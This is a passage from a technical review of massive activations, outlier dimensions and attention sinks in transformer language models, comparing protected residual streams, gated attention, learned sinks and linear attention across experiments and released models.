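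$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. If the conflict between the two roles causes spikes, $C$ should stay free of them.

It did not. The table gives results for models with 290 million parameters. The outlier ratio is the average magnitude of the largest channel divided by that of the median channel. First-token concentration is the outlier channel's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

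| Stream | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

At 160 million parameters, the protected stream had a concentration of 3.04 and a ratio of 13, compared with a ratio of 34 in the standard model. All the designs reached similar perplexity at each size. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever their output is read from, because the outlier is useful.

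These outliers are far smaller than massive activations. Multiplying the two measures shows that, at the first token, the outlier channel is about 24 times the median channel's average in the protected stream and 29 times in the standard model, both well below 1,000 times. The standard model's outlier is also no larger at the first token than at other tokens, so it is better described as an outlier dimension.

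The protected stream may also have copied its outlier from the scratch stream instead of rebuilding it. The protected stream accumulates copies of the scratch stream, and $P$ starts training as the identity map. Channel 22 is the largest in both streams, as expected from copying. Copying alone doesn't easily explain why the outlier became more concentrated on the first token, especially under the stronger penalty, but each design was trained only once.

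Vemula's result is compatible with the 7B experiments because the two projects changed different things. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization that makes a large value useful, or gave heads another way to switch off. Vemula's blocks still took a normalized vector as input and used ordinary softmax attention, so the scratch stream still had the conditions that favor outliers. When Vemula normalized queries and keys, the outlier shrank and was no longer concentrated on the first token.

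The normalization runs made the values small but kept the attention sinks, so the first token retained its special role. In Vemula's protected stream, the outlier was also smaller but stood out more at the first token. Both results fit the idea that models with softmax attention benefit from a distinctive first token but don't need its values to be enormous.

McClendon and colleagues set the weights that write to the largest channel to zero at every layer of their 51-million-parameter model, but the massive activation returned when they resumed training. They had not changed the design, so whatever caused the spike the first time was still there. The spike does not depend on one particular channel, since three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds have no top-three channels in common.

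### Released models

Some released models already use these designs. Qiu and colleagues measured several in January 2026, so newer models may differ.

| Model | Attention | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Standard | Above 1,000 at the first token, in channels 1423 and 1806 | Channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No gate or learned sink reported | Present | Present |
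| Qwen3-Next | Gated, mixed with linear attention | None prominent; largest value 38.5 | Channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sink in each head | None | Present |

The displayed activations are averages over all layers, which could hide a spike that lasts only a layer or two. Even so, gates and learned sinks appear to remove massive activations but leave outlier dimensions.

The linear attention layers in Qwen3-Next may also help reduce the spikes. These layers summarize earlier tokens in a fixed-size state and don't use a softmax, so their weights don't have to add up to one. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments, replacing some of the ordinary attention layers with linear ones lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,800, and gating the remaining layers lowered it to 1,100.

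Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, combines 69 linear attention layers with 24 gated attention layers. It also changes the residual stream. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each block reads a weighted combination of at most nine vectors: the token's lookup vector, summaries of completed groups of layers, and the current group's running total. An early spike would therefore persist at full size only if later layers kept giving its source a large weight. The developers' report doesn't include measurements of sinks or activations.

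*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with three linear attention layers for every ordinary one. The model uses Kimi K3's type of linear attention instead of Qwen3-Next's, a change that lowered the loss by about 0.02 in smaller models. A literature search found no activation measurements for this model either.

### Where the sensitivity goes

A literature search found no experiment that deletes the largest remaining activations from a model trained without spikes. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect, based on measurements from Kim and colleagues. The error factor for removing a value is $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the value's share of the vector's squared length. The table applies this factor to the average largest value and the average longest vector in each model.

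| Model | Largest value | Longest vector | Share of squared length | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1B, standard | 11,839.5 | 11,854.5 | 99.7% | about 400 |
| Qwen 1B, gated | 87.2 | 146.3 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Pythia-410M, standard | 320.0 | 379.2 | 71% | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, gated | 67.4 | 108.4 | 39% | 1.6 |

These figures are averages over texts and layers, the largest value may not be in the longest vector, and the formula covers only one normalization step. Still, in the gated Qwen model, the extreme mismatch between the effects of changing a spike slightly and removing it should mostly disappear. Spikes should also distort fitted linear maps much less, because the squared length of the longest vector is about 6,600 times smaller.

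Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of both Qwen models to predict the next token. In layers 8 to 28, the classifiers for the standard model initially did worse than uniform guessing, while those for the gated model did much better. Standardizing each channel removed most of the gap. The gap that remained in layers 8 to 17 disappeared when they left out the first token, and training for longer at a lower learning rate also largely closed the gap. The two models evidently contain similar amounts of linearly readable information, but the spikes make it harder to fit a classifier. This tests what a linear map can read from a layer, not how well one can replace the layer. The search found no linearity scores or Jacobian measurements for models trained to avoid spikes.

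Some designs move the sensitivity into parameters. Qiu and colleagues tried multiplying each channel by a learned number before RMSNorm. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, but some learned numbers grew large, including one of 7.19 in a larger model. Suppose a channel supplies 10% of a token's squared length in the stream. Multiplying it by 7.19 raises its share to 85% if the other channels keep their size, and the error factor rises from 1.1 to 6.7. The stream would look almost ordinary, but the normalization would still depend mostly on one channel. A check for spikes in such a model should therefore use the vector after this multiplication.

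A learned sink moves the dependence from the spikes into the softmax. In one version, each head has a learned number $b$ that adds $e^b$ to the denominator of its attention weights. If this term takes 90% of the weight, deleting it makes the head's output ten times larger, and lowering $b$ by only 0.1 raises the output by about 9%. The head's dependence on $b$ would at least be visible in a derivative, whereas the derivative at a large spike is close to zero.

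Gates can still cause errors in a linear model, but less severe ones. A sigmoid gate at 0.01 is almost closed, and setting its input to zero opens it to 0.5. The linear estimate is 0.056, which understates the change by a factor of about 11. For a gate at 0.116, the average in the original large model, the factor is only 1.8. The model also would not have to depend on any single activation, because the dependence is spread over many gates and each uses the whole normalized vector. Deleting the gates could still do great damage, because every head that had learned to switch off would start writing to the residual stream.
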